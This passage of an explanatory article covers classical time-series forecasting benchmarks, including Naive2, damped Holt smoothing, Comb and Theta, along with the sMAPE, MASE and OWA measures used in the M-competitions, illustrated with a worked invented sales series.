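# Classical forecasting benchmarks: Auto-ARIMA, Comb, Theta and damped Holt smoothing, and why competitions still use them

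## What is a forecasting benchmark, and how is a forecast scored against it?

In time series forecasting, a benchmark (or baseline) is a known method that researchers run on the same data as a new method to judge the new method's accuracy. An average error of 12% is hard to interpret by itself, because some series hardly change from month to month and others vary widely. It is easier to interpret if we know that a familiar method's average error on the same series is 14%.

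Four statistical methods that need little computation often serve as the benchmark: damped Holt smoothing; Comb, which averages the forecasts of three smoothing methods; the Theta method; and automatic ARIMA. They owe much of their standing to the M-competitions, forecasting contests that the researcher Spyros Makridakis has led since 1982. The organisers compare many methods on the same time series and publish each one's forecast errors.

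### Series, horizon and held-out values

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's sales in each quarter. The last known value marks the forecast origin, and the horizon, h, is how many periods ahead a forecast reaches. Many series have a trend, a lasting movement up or down, and many have seasonality, a pattern that repeats over a fixed period such as a year. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither word has a precise formal definition. In practice, both mean some smoothed version of the series.

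The quarterly series in M4, the fourth competition, have strong trends and much weaker seasonality. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) measured both on a scale where values near 1 mean a strong pattern. The average was above 0.94 for trend and 0.34 for seasonality. The quarterly series are also short, with about 92 observations on average.

To test a method, researchers split each series in two. They fit the method to the earlier part (the history, or training set) and compare its forecasts with the later part (the held-out values, or test set). The split is necessary because a method can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore warns that errors on the training set don't reliably indicate errors on new data.

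Competitions usually fix a single origin for each series, and entrants forecast the whole held-out stretch at once without seeing it. In M4 that stretch was 18 months for monthly series and eight quarters for quarterly ones. A fixed origin guards against leaks from the test set, but Hewamalage and colleagues note that each series then provides only one forecast for each step ahead, and that forecast may fall in an unusual year. Competitions compensate by using many series.

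### Three naive forecasts

The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value at every horizon. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is unpredictable and averages zero, no other method can be expected to do better, and any win over the naive forecast is luck. Share prices are close to random walks.

The naive forecast ignores seasonality, so it carries a December figure into January. The seasonal naive forecast instead repeats the last observed value from the same season, so every future second quarter equals the last observed second quarter. This keeps the seasonal pattern but ignores any growth during the year.

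Naive2 avoids both faults. It removes the seasonal pattern from the history, repeats the last adjusted value, and then puts the pattern back. The removal step is classical seasonal adjustment. Forecasters generally use its multiplicative form for economic data, where seasonal swings tend to grow with the level of the series. In that form, each observation is the product of a trend, a seasonal factor and a remainder, so dividing by the seasonal factor gives the adjusted value (OTexts, *Time series components*).

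Take an invented shop with three years of quarterly sales, in thousands, and a fourth year that the tester holds back.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 100 | 130 | 90 |
| Year 2 | 88 | 110 | 143 | 99 |
| Year 3 | 96 | 120 | 156 | 108 |
| Year 4 (held out) | 105 | 130 | 165 | 114 |

The adjustment starts by estimating the trend with a centred moving average. A year has four quarters and therefore no middle one, so the average spans five quarters and gives the two end ones half weight. For the third quarter of year 1 it is (40 + 100 + 130 + 90 + 44) / 4 = 101. Actual sales were 130, and 130 / 101 = 1.287, so that quarter ran about 29% above trend. The same sum for the third quarter of year 2 gives 143 / 111 = 1.288. (The first two and last two quarters of the history have too few neighbours for a moving average and drop out here.)

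Averaging the ratios for each quarter gives seasonal indices of 0.828, 1.010, 1.288 and 0.873. Quarterly indices have to add up to four, or the adjustment would shift the level of the whole series. These add up to 3.998, so the final rescaling barely changes them.

Naive2 forecasts year 4 from the last observation, 108, which came in a weak quarter. Its seasonally adjusted value is 108 / 0.873 = 123.7. Multiplying 123.7 by each quarter's seasonal index gives forecasts of 102, 125, 159 and 108. The seasonal naive forecast for the same year is 96, 120, 156 and 108, and the plain naive forecast is 108 in every quarter.

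The M4 organisers' benchmark code, which *R/benchmarks.R* reproduces in an R package, seasonally adjusts a series only if it passes a test for seasonality. A series with fewer than three full cycles of history fails automatically. For the rest, the code computes the correlation between the series and itself one full cycle earlier, and the series passes if that correlation exceeds a threshold. The invented shop barely passes, with a correlation of 0.5733 against a threshold of 0.5727, which suggests that three years of data can supply little evidence of a seasonal pattern, even when the pattern is easy to see. If a series fails the test or has only yearly data, Naive2 and the naive forecast are identical.

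The code applies this seasonal adjustment before Naive2 and every smoothing method it contains. Differences in accuracy among those methods therefore come from how they handle level and trend rather than seasonality.

### Simple exponential smoothing

Naive2 puts all its weight on one observation. Simple exponential smoothing (SES) spreads the weight over the whole history, with recent values counting most. It keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, ℓ, and updates it with each new observation y:

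ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α) ℓₜ₋₁

The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each forecast error moves the estimated level. Suppose the current level, which is also the forecast, is 128, the next observation is 133, and α is 0.3. The observation is 5 above the forecast, so the level rises by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to 129.5.

Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself shows why the smoothing is called exponential. The latest observation has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on, so the weights decline exponentially. Hyndman tabulates these weights in his course slides, *Exponentially weighted forecasts*. When α is 0.2, the latest three observations have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so older observations still affect the forecast. When α is 0.8, the weights are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the last two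 observations. When α is 1, SES is the same as the naive forecast. Software normally chooses the α that would have given the smallest one-step errors on past data.

SES has no notion of direction, so its forecast is the same at every horizon:

ŷ at T + h = ℓ at T, for h = 1, 2, 3, …

Here T is the forecast origin and the hat marks a forecast. The forecasts form a flat line on a chart. SES ends at a level of 121.1 when run on the shop's adjusted sales with α = 0.5 and the first adjusted value as the starting level. Applying the seasonal indices gives forecasts of 100, 122, 156 and 106. All four are below the Naive2 forecasts because the shop's sales have been growing steadily, and an average of past values lags behind a growing series. Damped, Comb and Theta all start from SES and differ mainly in what they add to correct for this lag.

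### sMAPE, MASE and OWA

If you average the raw errors across thousands of series, the series with the largest values will dominate the result. M4 uses two measures, which remove the effect of scale in different ways.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100% / h) × Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / ((|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|) / 2)

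The sum runs over the h held-out periods. For Naive2 on the shop, the four terms are 3 / 103.5, 5 / 127.5, 6 / 162 and 6 / 111, which average 3.98%.

sMAPE is symmetric only in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves the result unchanged. A forecast that is 10 too low still gets a larger error than one that is 10 too high. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 gives 10.5% and a forecast of 110 gives 9.5%. A more serious problem is that dividing by numbers near zero can make a percentage error enormous or undefined. According to Häußer, M4's organisers avoided this by leaving out low-volume series and adding a constant to others so that no value fell below 10.

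Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, had already rejected every measure in use in the first and third competitions on grounds of this kind. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a replacement. It divides the average error by the average error that a naive forecast would have made, one step at a time, within the history:

MASE = (mean of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the held-out periods) / (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history)

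Here m is the number of periods in a season, so M4 scaled quarterly errors (m = 4) by the changes from one year to the next. The shop's sales rose by 8, 10, 13 and 9 in year 2 and by the same amounts in year 3, an average of 10. Naive2's forecasts for year 4 were off by 3, 5, 6 and 6, an average of 5, so its MASE is 5 / 10 = 0.50.

MASE divides a method's mean absolute error on the held-out period by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error on the history, so a MASE below 1 doesn't show that the method beat the seasonal naive forecast on the held-out period. On this series, the seasonal naive forecast itself has a MASE of 0.85 because growth slowed a little in year 4. Showing that one method beat another requires comparing their errors on the same held-out values.

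M4's overall weighted average (OWA) makes that comparison. It divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive2 and takes the mean of the two ratios:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 has an OWA of 1 by construction, and lower is better. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the organisers ranked the point forecasts (single best guesses) by OWA. The table below scores the four forecasts of year 4 so far, along with those of an imaginary new method.

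| Method | Forecasts for year 4 | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 108, 108, 108, 108 | 17.12% | 2.20 | 4.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 96, 120, 156, 108 | 6.99% | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| SES, adjusted data | 100, 122, 156, 106 | 6.03% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Naive2 | 102, 125, 159, 108 | 3.98% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New method | 101, 126, 160, 119 | 3.59% | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The new method's OWA is the mean of 3.59 / 3.98 and 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. This is usually taken to mean that the method is on average 10% better than Naive2, as *Neural forecasting at scale* (2021) explains. If it were compared only with the seasonal naive forecast, it would look 48% better. SES does badly here because the shop's growth is so smooth that the latest adjusted value is an excellent guide. Its averaging would help on a noisier series without a trend.

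The 10% is an average of two improvements, which can differ. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) works through an example at the scale of M4, in which a method has a MASE of 1.63 against 1.91 for Naive2 and an sMAPE of 12.65% against 13.56%. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93, so the method is about 15% better by MASE and 7% better by sMAPE. The OWA, which is the average of the two ratios, is 0.89.

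When there are many series, OWA averages each measure over all of them before dividing by Naive2's average, as the formula in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) shows. That paper also gives a separate series-level version, which is strictly what the shop's table contains. The order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose Naive2 has an sMAPE of 2% on one series and 20% on another, and a new method has 4% and 18%. Both average 11%, so the ratio is 1.00 and the methods tie. The ratios for the separate series are 2.0 and 0.9, and their average of 1.45 would make the new method look much worse. Series that are hard to forecast therefore count for more in the official figure.

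Measures can rank methods differently because they weight errors differently. sMAPE scales an error by the size of the value, and MASE scales it by how much the series changed in the past. Measures built on squared errors favour forecasts of the mean, while those built on absolute errors favour forecasts of the median. In Häußer's test on a sample of quarterly M4 series, a small neural network came second by average MASE and third by OWA. Forecasters have never agreed on a best measure, but Cerqueira (2025) observes in *ModelRadar* that on large enough samples the same method comes first on most measures. A small gap in OWA on a few dozen series is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap on 100,000.

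### The four benchmarks and the six competitions

In outline, the four methods work as follows.

- Damped Holt smoothing (Damped) adds a second equation to SES for the trend, and shrinks that trend by a fixed factor at each step ahead so that the forecast levels off.
- Comb is the equal-weight average of three forecasts: SES, Damped, and Holt smoothing, which extends the trend as a straight line.
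- Theta, the winner of the third competition, is equivalent to SES plus a drift of half the fitted linear trend.
- Auto-ARIMA is an algorithm that picks a model without an analyst from the ARIMA family, whose members forecast from past values, past errors and differencing (replacing values by the changes between them).

The contests that made these methods into yardsticks grew from about a thousand series to 100,000, and later moved to shop sales and financial markets. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, describe the aim as learning from evidence how to forecast more accurately, and M4 alone compared 61 methods. In the table, the years for M1 to M3 are those of the published results, and the years for M4 to M6 are those in which the contests ran.

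| Competition | Year | Series | What entrants forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series | Later values of each series |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 series: 23 from four companies, 6 macroeconomic | Values still in the future, in two yearly rounds |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 series from business, finance, economics and demography | Later values of each series |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 series, 95% of them yearly, quarterly or monthly | Later values, with optional 95% intervals |
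| M5 | 2020 | About 42,000 linked daily series of Walmart sales | Unit sales and their uncertainty |
| M6 | 2022 to 2023 | 100 traded assets: 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds | How the assets' returns would rank, alongside investment decisions |

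## How do damped Holt smoothing and the Comb average produce a forecast?

SES lags behind a growing series because it tracks only a level. Charles Holt added a running estimate of the trend. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2006) traces his method to a 1957 memorandum that wasn't published until 2004, although his ideas became widely known from 1960. Damped is Holt's method with one more parameter, and Comb averages the forecasts of SES, Holt and Damped.

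### Holt's level and trend

Holt smoothing updates two quantities with each new observation:

ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β) bₜ₋₁

Here b is the trend, the estimated change per period, and β is a second smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. The level equation is the same as in SES, except that it first adds one period's trend to the old level. The trend equation averages the latest change in the level with the previous trend.

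Suppose the level is 94 and the trend is 4, so the forecast for the next period is 98. The actual observation is 102. If α and β are both 0.5, the new level is 100, halfway between 98 and 102. The level has risen by 6, so the new trend is 5, halfway between 6 and the old trend of 4.

The forecast extends the latest trend as a straight line:

ŷ at T + h = ℓ + h × b

With a level of 100 and a trend of 5, Holt smoothing forecasts 105 for the next period and 150 for the tenth. In M1, methods that extended the trend in a straight line typically overshot at long horizons.

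### The damping factor

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, responded to that result by multiplying the trend by a damping factor, φ, wherever the previous trend appears:

ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φ bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β) φ bₜ₋₁

ŷ at T + h = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

The forecast rises by φb in the first period, φ²b in the second, and so on. The sum in brackets equals φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ). When φ is between 0 and 1, φʰ shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so the forecast levels off at

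ℓ + b × φ/(1 − φ)

If φ is 0, the trend disappears and the method is SES, while a φ of 1 gives Holt's method. A value above 1 would make the growth accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie thought dangerous in an automatic method.

The table shows the forecasts from a level of 100 and a trend of 5, with φ at 0.9.

| Steps ahead | SES | Holt | Damped | Comb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 104.5 | 103.2 |
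| 5 | 100 | 125 | 118.4 | 114.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 | 129.3 | 126.4 |
| 18 | 100 | 190 | 138.2 | 142.7 |
| Limit | 100 | none | 145 | none |

Comb never levels off, because one of the three forecasts it averages, Holt's, continues the trend in a straight line. It initially projects a smaller change than Damped, but with these numbers it projects a larger one from the 14th step, which is within M4's 18-month horizon for monthly series.

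### Why damping helps

A trend estimated from a short history is partly noise, and even a real trend may soon end. Without damping, Holt's method multiplies any error in the trend by the horizon, so if the estimated trend is too high by 1 per step, the ten-step forecast is too high by 10. With damping at φ = 0.9, the same error adds 5.9 at ten steps and less than 9 at any horizon.

Gardner and McKenzie tested the idea on M1's 1,001 series. They used the organisers' seasonal indices and chose the parameters that minimised squared one-step errors on the historical data. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error at selected horizons. Only monthly series were forecast 12 and 18 steps ahead.

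| Steps ahead | Damped | Holt, refitted | Holt, as run in M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 48.3% |
| Overall | 16.2% | 18.1% | 22.9% |

The two Holt columns differ in how the starting level and trend were set. The M1 organisers ran the method backwards through the series, which often produced negative starting forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie used a regression line instead. At 18 steps, the better starting values cut the error by 23.5 percentage points and damping cut it by another 3.1. Much of Holt's poor showing in M1 therefore came from its starting values. Damping helped the typical series less, cutting the overall median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, which suggests that it helps mostly by preventing some very large misses.

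The damped trend also did well in practice, according to its inventor. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, describes working on US Navy inventories in the 1980s, when forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high and left excess stock. Replacing SES with Damped would let the Navy either cut its inventory investment by 7% ($30 million) or keep the same investment and cut the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26. A straight-line trend consistently overestimated demand.

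*Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) presents a model under which damped forecasts have the smallest expected squared error. In each period, the current trend continues with probability φ. Otherwise it ends, and a new slope, unrelated to the old one, replaces it.

The damped forecast follows from this model. The chance that today's trend survives for k more periods is φᵏ. New slopes average zero, so the expected growth in period k is φᵏb. Adding up the periods gives the sum in the forecast equation. The trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average, which is 9 periods when φ is 0.9 and 1 period when φ is 0.5. The limit of 145 in the example is the current level plus 9 periods of growth at 5 each. The smooth curve is an average over many possible futures, each of which may contain straight runs and abrupt breaks.

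This reading reversed McKenzie and Gardner's 1985 view that a straight line is roughly right at first and damping corrects it in later periods. They now argued that interrupted trends are closer to how real series behave, and that the straight line is just a good approximation over short horizons. Accurate damped forecasts can't prove this, because a second model produces the same point forecasts. In that model the slope decays by the factor φ each period and receives random shocks, with no sudden restarts. They note that the model with restarts requires much wider prediction intervals.

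Gardner and McKenzie (2009) give a more practical explanation in *Why the damped trend works*. Fitting Damped amounts to choosing among at least eleven methods, because certain parameter values turn it into a simpler method. They fitted it to the 3,003 M3 series with two sets of starting values and recorded which method resulted.

| Method that the fitted parameters define | Start from first five observations | Start from whole history |
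|---|---|---|
| Damped proper | 43% | 28% |
| SES plus an initial trend that fades | 25% | 24% |
| Random walk plus an initial trend that fades | 8% | 10% |
| Holt | 10% | 2% |
| SES | under 1% | under 1% |
| Any method with damping | 84% | 70% |

The shares depend heavily on the starting values, so they are weak evidence of how many series have fading trends. The starting values hardly affected accuracy, with an average sMAPE of 13.5% for one set and 13.8% for the other.

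M4's version of Damped is less flexible because it uses an R function that by default keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98, according to R Documentation's *Exponential smoothing state space model*. The fit therefore can't exactly match SES or Holt, but the range still allows very different forecasts. From a level of 100 and a trend of 5, the ten-step forecast is 117.9 when φ is 0.8 and 144.8 when it is 0.98. The textbook section *7.2 Trend methods* recommends the same limits and describes 0.9 as a relatively low value that exaggerates damping for illustration.

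### When damping hurts

Damping makes forecasts less accurate when growth is steady. If the series in the example keeps rising by 5 per period, it reaches 150 after ten periods. Holt is then exactly right, Damped is 20.7 too low and Comb is 23.6 too low. Gardner concedes that the damped trend may under-forecast strongly trending series.

Fitting φ to the data limits the harm that damping can do. At φ = 0.98, Damped keeps 93% of Holt's growth over six periods, the horizon for M4's yearly series. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a rival system in M1, damped the trend in every series by an amount that depended on the noise. Its median errors were good, but some of its errors were extremely large, which Gardner and McKenzie blamed on the compulsory damping.

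Damping helps least on yearly series. In a sample of 111 M1 series, the fitted φ was below 1 in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but in only about 20% of the yearly ones. Damped and Holt were about equally accurate on the yearly series. However, the sample included only 20 of them. In M3, damping occurred in 71% of yearly series with one set of starting values and 57% with the other, so the M1 figure may not be typical.

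Even a damped trend can make forecasts worse when a series has no lasting trend. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) compared forecasting methods on data from radiotherapy patients. Holt had the largest errors at long horizons, and damping reduced the problem without removing it. SES with α fixed at 0.25 had the best average score in all 12 combinations of patient group and horizon. Gardner's rule of thumb is that SES will do just as well whenever the fitted φ is below about 0.5. M4's Damped could never reach such a value because the R function limits φ to at least 0.8.

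### The Comb recipe

Makridakis and colleagues used Comb as the standard for judging M4 entries. The organisers' benchmark code, as reproduced in *R/benchmarks.R*, builds the forecast in four steps.

1. Test the series for seasonality and, if it passes, adjust it as for Naive2.
2. Fit SES, Holt and Damped separately to the resulting data, and extend each to the full horizon.
3. Restore the seasonal pattern in each forecast, repeating the last cycle of indices as often as necessary.
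4. Average the three results.

The threshold in the seasonality test depends on the correlations at lags shorter than a full cycle. Write r₁ for the correlation at a lag of one period, r₂ for two periods, and so on, with m periods in a season and n observations. The series passes if

|rₘ| > (1.645/√n) × √(1 + 2(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₘ₋₁²))

The multiplier 1.645 sets a 90% confidence level, so about one in ten series without seasonality should pass the test by chance if its assumptions hold. The invented shop has 12 quarters of history, and its first three correlations are 0.03, −0.47 and 0.04, so its threshold is 0.475 × 1.206 = 0.573.

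Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) object in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that the test assumes correlations at shorter lags are insignificant, whereas most M4 series are highly persistent. As a result, the test finds seasonality too often. For example, forty quarterly values on a perfectly straight line have no seasonality, but their correlation at a lag of four quarters is 0.70, above the threshold of 0.60, so the test classes them as seasonal. This does no harm here because every seasonal index comes out as 1, but in a noisy series the same error would turn noise into a seasonal pattern and repeat it in the forecasts. Castle and colleagues get fewer detections by applying the test to changes in the logarithm of the series, which removes most of the trend.

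The earlier example gave all the methods the same level and trend, but in practice each estimates its own. R Documentation's *Exponential smoothing forecasts* confirms that the functions in the M4 code estimate the starting values along with the smoothing parameters by default. The shop's estimates differ even when all three methods use an α of 0.5. SES ends at a level of 121.1. Holt and Damped also use a β of 0.5 and take their starting level and trend from the first two adjusted values. Holt ends at a level of 123.7 with a trend of 2.55 per quarter, while Damped, with φ at 0.9, ends at 123.2 with a trend of 2.32. Restoring the seasonal pattern gives these forecasts for year 4.

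| Method | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES | 100 | 122 | 156 | 106 | 7.5 |
| Holt | 105 | 130 | 169 | 117 | 1.75 |
| Damped | 104 | 128 | 166 | 114 | 1.0 |
| Comb | 103 | 127 | 164 | 112 | 2.0 |
| Actual sales | 105 | 130 | 165 | 114 | |

Naive2's average error for the same year was 5. Comb is much more accurate than Naive2 but less accurate than Holt and Damped, because a third of its weight is on SES, which forecasts steady growth poorly. Damped is the most accurate because growth happened to slow a little in year 4. If sales had stopped growing, SES would have been the most accurate of Comb's three components, and Comb would have been more accurate than Holt or Damped.

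### What Comb cannot represent

Comb's seasonal pattern is fixed. Each index is an average over the whole history, so if a shop's December index has climbed steadily from 1.2 to 1.4, Comb will use an index of about 1.3 to forecast next December. The Holt-Winters methods, described in Gardner's 2006 review, use an additional smoothing parameter to update the indices as new data arrive.

The seasonal pattern is also always multiplicative, so it doesn't fit a swing that stays at 20 units while the level doubles. The code adjusts for only one cycle, which the user specifies, but some series have more, such as hourly electricity demand, which has a daily and a weekly cycle. Holt and Damped also don't model growth by a constant percentage, since Holt adds the same amount each period and Damped adds less and less.

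The equations use only the series' own history, so prices, promotions, public holidays and the sales of related products affect a Comb forecast only through their past effects on the series. If a shop plans its first big price cut for next month, Comb will forecast as if the price were unchanged. According to Gardner's review, forecasters usually have to adjust for such events by judgment when the history contains no similar ones. For recurring events, they can add an index that works like a seasonal one.

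## How does the Theta method work, and is it as complicated as it first looked?

Theta also corrects the lag of SES by adding growth, but it takes the growth from a regression line through the whole history instead of a running trend. Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos presented it differently in *The theta model* (2000), as a way of splitting a series into lines with more or less curvature. Forecasters took notice when it won M3. Hyndman and Billah (2001) complained in *Unmasking the Theta method* that the original description involved "several pages of algebraic manipulation" and was hard to follow. They showed that Theta gives the same forecasts as SES with a constant drift.

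### Theta lines

The method works on seasonally adjusted data and starts from second differences, the changes in the change from one period to the next. If a series runs 99, 106, 108, it rises by 7 and then by 2, so the second difference is −5. A straight line has second differences of zero, so they measure how sharply a series bends at each point. Theta multiplies them all by a coefficient θ and builds a new series, a theta line, that bends by the resulting amounts:

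Zₜ − 2Zₜ₋₁ + Zₜ₋₂ = θ (yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂)

This equation determines the bends in Z but not its height or tilt. The method sets those by least squares, so that Z lies as close as possible to the data.

The result has a simple formula. Z and θy have the same second differences, so they can differ only by a straight line. The least-squares choice of that line is 1 − θ times the ordinary regression line of the data on time, A + Bt. Therefore

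Zₜ(θ) = θ yₜ + (1 − θ)(A + B t)

A theta line multiplies each observation's distance from the regression line by θ. Those distances average zero and have no trend, so every theta line has the same mean and slope as the data. The table shows this for five invented observations.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (regression line) | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 108 |
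| θ = 1 (the data) | 99 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 117 | 108 |
| θ = 2 | 98 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 118 | 108 |

Values of θ below 1 flatten the short-term movements and leave the long-term direction. Values above 1 exaggerate the short-term movements.

### The standard recipe

Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, give the standard recipe in five steps.

1. Test the series for seasonality and adjust it if it passes, as for Comb.
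2. Calculate the θ = 0 and θ = 2 lines.
3. Extend the θ = 0 line as a straight line, and forecast the θ = 2 line by SES.
4. Average the two forecasts with equal weights.
5. Multiply by the seasonal indices.

The equal weights are justified because the θ = 2 line is twice the data minus the regression line, so averaging the two lines gives back the original data.

For the invented shop, the regression line through the twelve adjusted values rises by 2.48 per quarter. With α = 0.5, the forecasts for year 4 are as follows.

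| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 line, extended | 126.0 | 128.5 | 131.0 | 133.5 |
| θ = 2 line, by SES | 121.2 | 121.2 | 121.2 | 121.2 |
| Average | 123.6 | 124.9 | 126.1 | 127.3 |
| Theta forecast, with seasonality | 102 | 126 | 162 | 111 |
| Actual sales | 105 | 130 | 165 | 114 |

Theta's average error is 3.25, compared with 5 for Naive2, 2 for Comb and 1 for Damped. Theta does worse than Comb here because the shop's growth is steady. Like Comb, it uses fixed seasonal indices, so it forecasts poorly when the seasonal pattern drifts.

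### Why the recipe reduces to SES with drift

An SES forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Running SES on "twice the data minus the line" therefore gives twice the SES forecast of the data minus the SES forecast of the line. Averaging this with the extended regression line gives

forecast = ½ × (extended line) + ½ × (2 × SES of data − SES of line)

= SES of data + ½ × (extended line − SES of line)

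The half weight cancels the doubled curvature, so the Theta forecast is the ordinary SES forecast plus half the amount by which SES would under-forecast the regression line.

That amount has two parts. The first is the line's rise of B × h between the forecast origin and the horizon. The second is the lag SES already has at the origin, because each period the line rises by B and SES closes only a fraction α of the gap. On a long series, this lag settles at B(1 − α)/α, so the total is B(h − 1 + 1/α).

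On a short series, the lag has had less time to build up. If SES starts from the first value and there are n observations, the exact formula is

ŷ at T + h = ℓ + (B/2) × (h − 1 + [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]/α)

Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) use this formula for Theta in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*. The term (1 − α)ⁿ is the small-sample correction, which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

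With an SES level of 100, a slope of 4, an α of 0.5 and a long series, the forecast for three steps ahead is 100 + 2 × (2 + 2) = 108.

The recipe gives the same answer. If the history is a straight line, SES lags it by 4, so the line is at 104 at the origin and reaches 116 three periods later. All the theta lines coincide with the data, so the SES forecast of the θ = 2 line is 100. The average of 116 and 100 is 108.

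Adding three periods of half the slope to the SES level would give only 106. The missing 2 comes from the lag. In SES with drift, the level rises by the drift b in every period of the history as well as in the forecast:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + b + α × (forecast error)

With b = 2, this level settles at 102 instead of 100, and three more periods of drift take it to 108.

The small-sample correction matters when α is low and the history is short. With 20 observations and a slope of 4, it lowers the three-step forecast by 2.4 if α is 0.1, but its effect is negligible if α is 0.5.

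The same α also minimises the one-step errors of both versions, because the drift model's errors are exactly half those of SES on the θ = 2 line. When Fiorucci and colleagues ran both versions on the M3 data, the average sMAPE was 13.05% for the theta lines and 13.08% for SES with half the slope as drift, a difference they attributed to imperfect numerical optimisers.

Unlike the original recipe, the drift version is a full statistical model, so it also provides prediction intervals. If σ is the standard deviation of the one-step errors, the standard error at horizon h is σ√(1 + (h − 1)α²). With a σ of 5, the 95% interval around the forecast of 108 runs from 96 to 120. The formula ignores uncertainty about the slope and assumes normally distributed errors. Zaborowski and colleagues used past errors to recalibrate Theta's predictive distributions on 14,407 monthly M4 series, which improved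 the average score of those distributions by up to 4.6%.

The calculation is very fast. In the same study, a Theta forecast for one series took 8.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for automatic selection among exponential smoothing models and 1.1 seconds for Auto-ARIMA.

### What halving the slope does

On a straight series, Theta's forecast is halfway between the SES forecast and the true value at every horizon. In the example, SES forecasts 100, the true value is 116 and Theta forecasts 108. If growth stops at the forecast origin, the series stays at 104, so Theta is 4 too high and the extended line is 12 too high. Half the slope is the expected growth if the trend is equally likely to continue throughout the horizon or to have just ended.

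Damping also reduces the trend, but in a different pattern. The next table shows the growth each method adds after the origin when the estimated trend is 4 per period and φ is 0.9.

| Steps ahead | Holt | Damped | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 16.9 | 12 |
| 12 | 48 | 25.8 | 24 |
| 18 | 72 | 30.6 | 36 |
| Limit | none | 36 | none |

Theta's forecast rises more slowly than Damped's at first, but it never levels off, and it overtakes Damped's at the 14th step. If the fitted φ were 0.98, Damped would add 59.8 after 18 steps, whereas Theta always halves the slope, however strong the evidence for a trend.

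Holt and Damped track the recent trend, while Theta's regression line gives the whole history equal weight. Suppose a long series grows by 4 per period for the first half of its history and is flat for the second half. The regression slope is about 2, so Theta forecasts growth of about 1 per period. The trend estimated by Holt or Damped will normally have faded to almost nothing by the end of the series. But a few unusual recent observations can distort that estimate while barely changing the regression slope.

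Fiorucci and colleagues also tested whether estimating the drift from the data worked better than fixing it at half the slope. They chose the drift that minimised the squared one-step errors in the history. The median percentage error on M3 fell slightly, from 6.30% to 6.21%, but the average sMAPE rose from 13.08% to 13.98% because of some very large errors. Fixing the drift at half the slope therefore seems to help mainly by preventing occasional large errors, much as damping does.

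### The inventors' reply

Theta's inventors and their co-authors accept the algebra for the standard recipe but deny that it describes the whole method. In another paper called *The theta model*, Nikolopoulos, Assimakopoulos and colleagues (2011) asked whether Theta is a special case of SES with drift. They reported that Theta was more accurate by 0.30% on M3's quarterly series and by 0.36% on its "other" series.

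The results differ because the inventors submitted a different version of the method to M3. The abstract of *The theta model* from 2000 suggests that they used the θ = 0 and θ = 2 lines for all 3,003 series. According to Fiorucci and colleagues, they did so only for the monthly series and used other coefficients and extrapolation methods for the rest.

Published results fit the second account. *Forecasting with a hybrid method utilizing data smoothing* (Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, 2019) compares the original M3 entry with the standard recipe by sMAPE.

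| M3 series | Original entry | Standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.90% | 16.73% |
| Quarterly | 8.96% | 9.29% |
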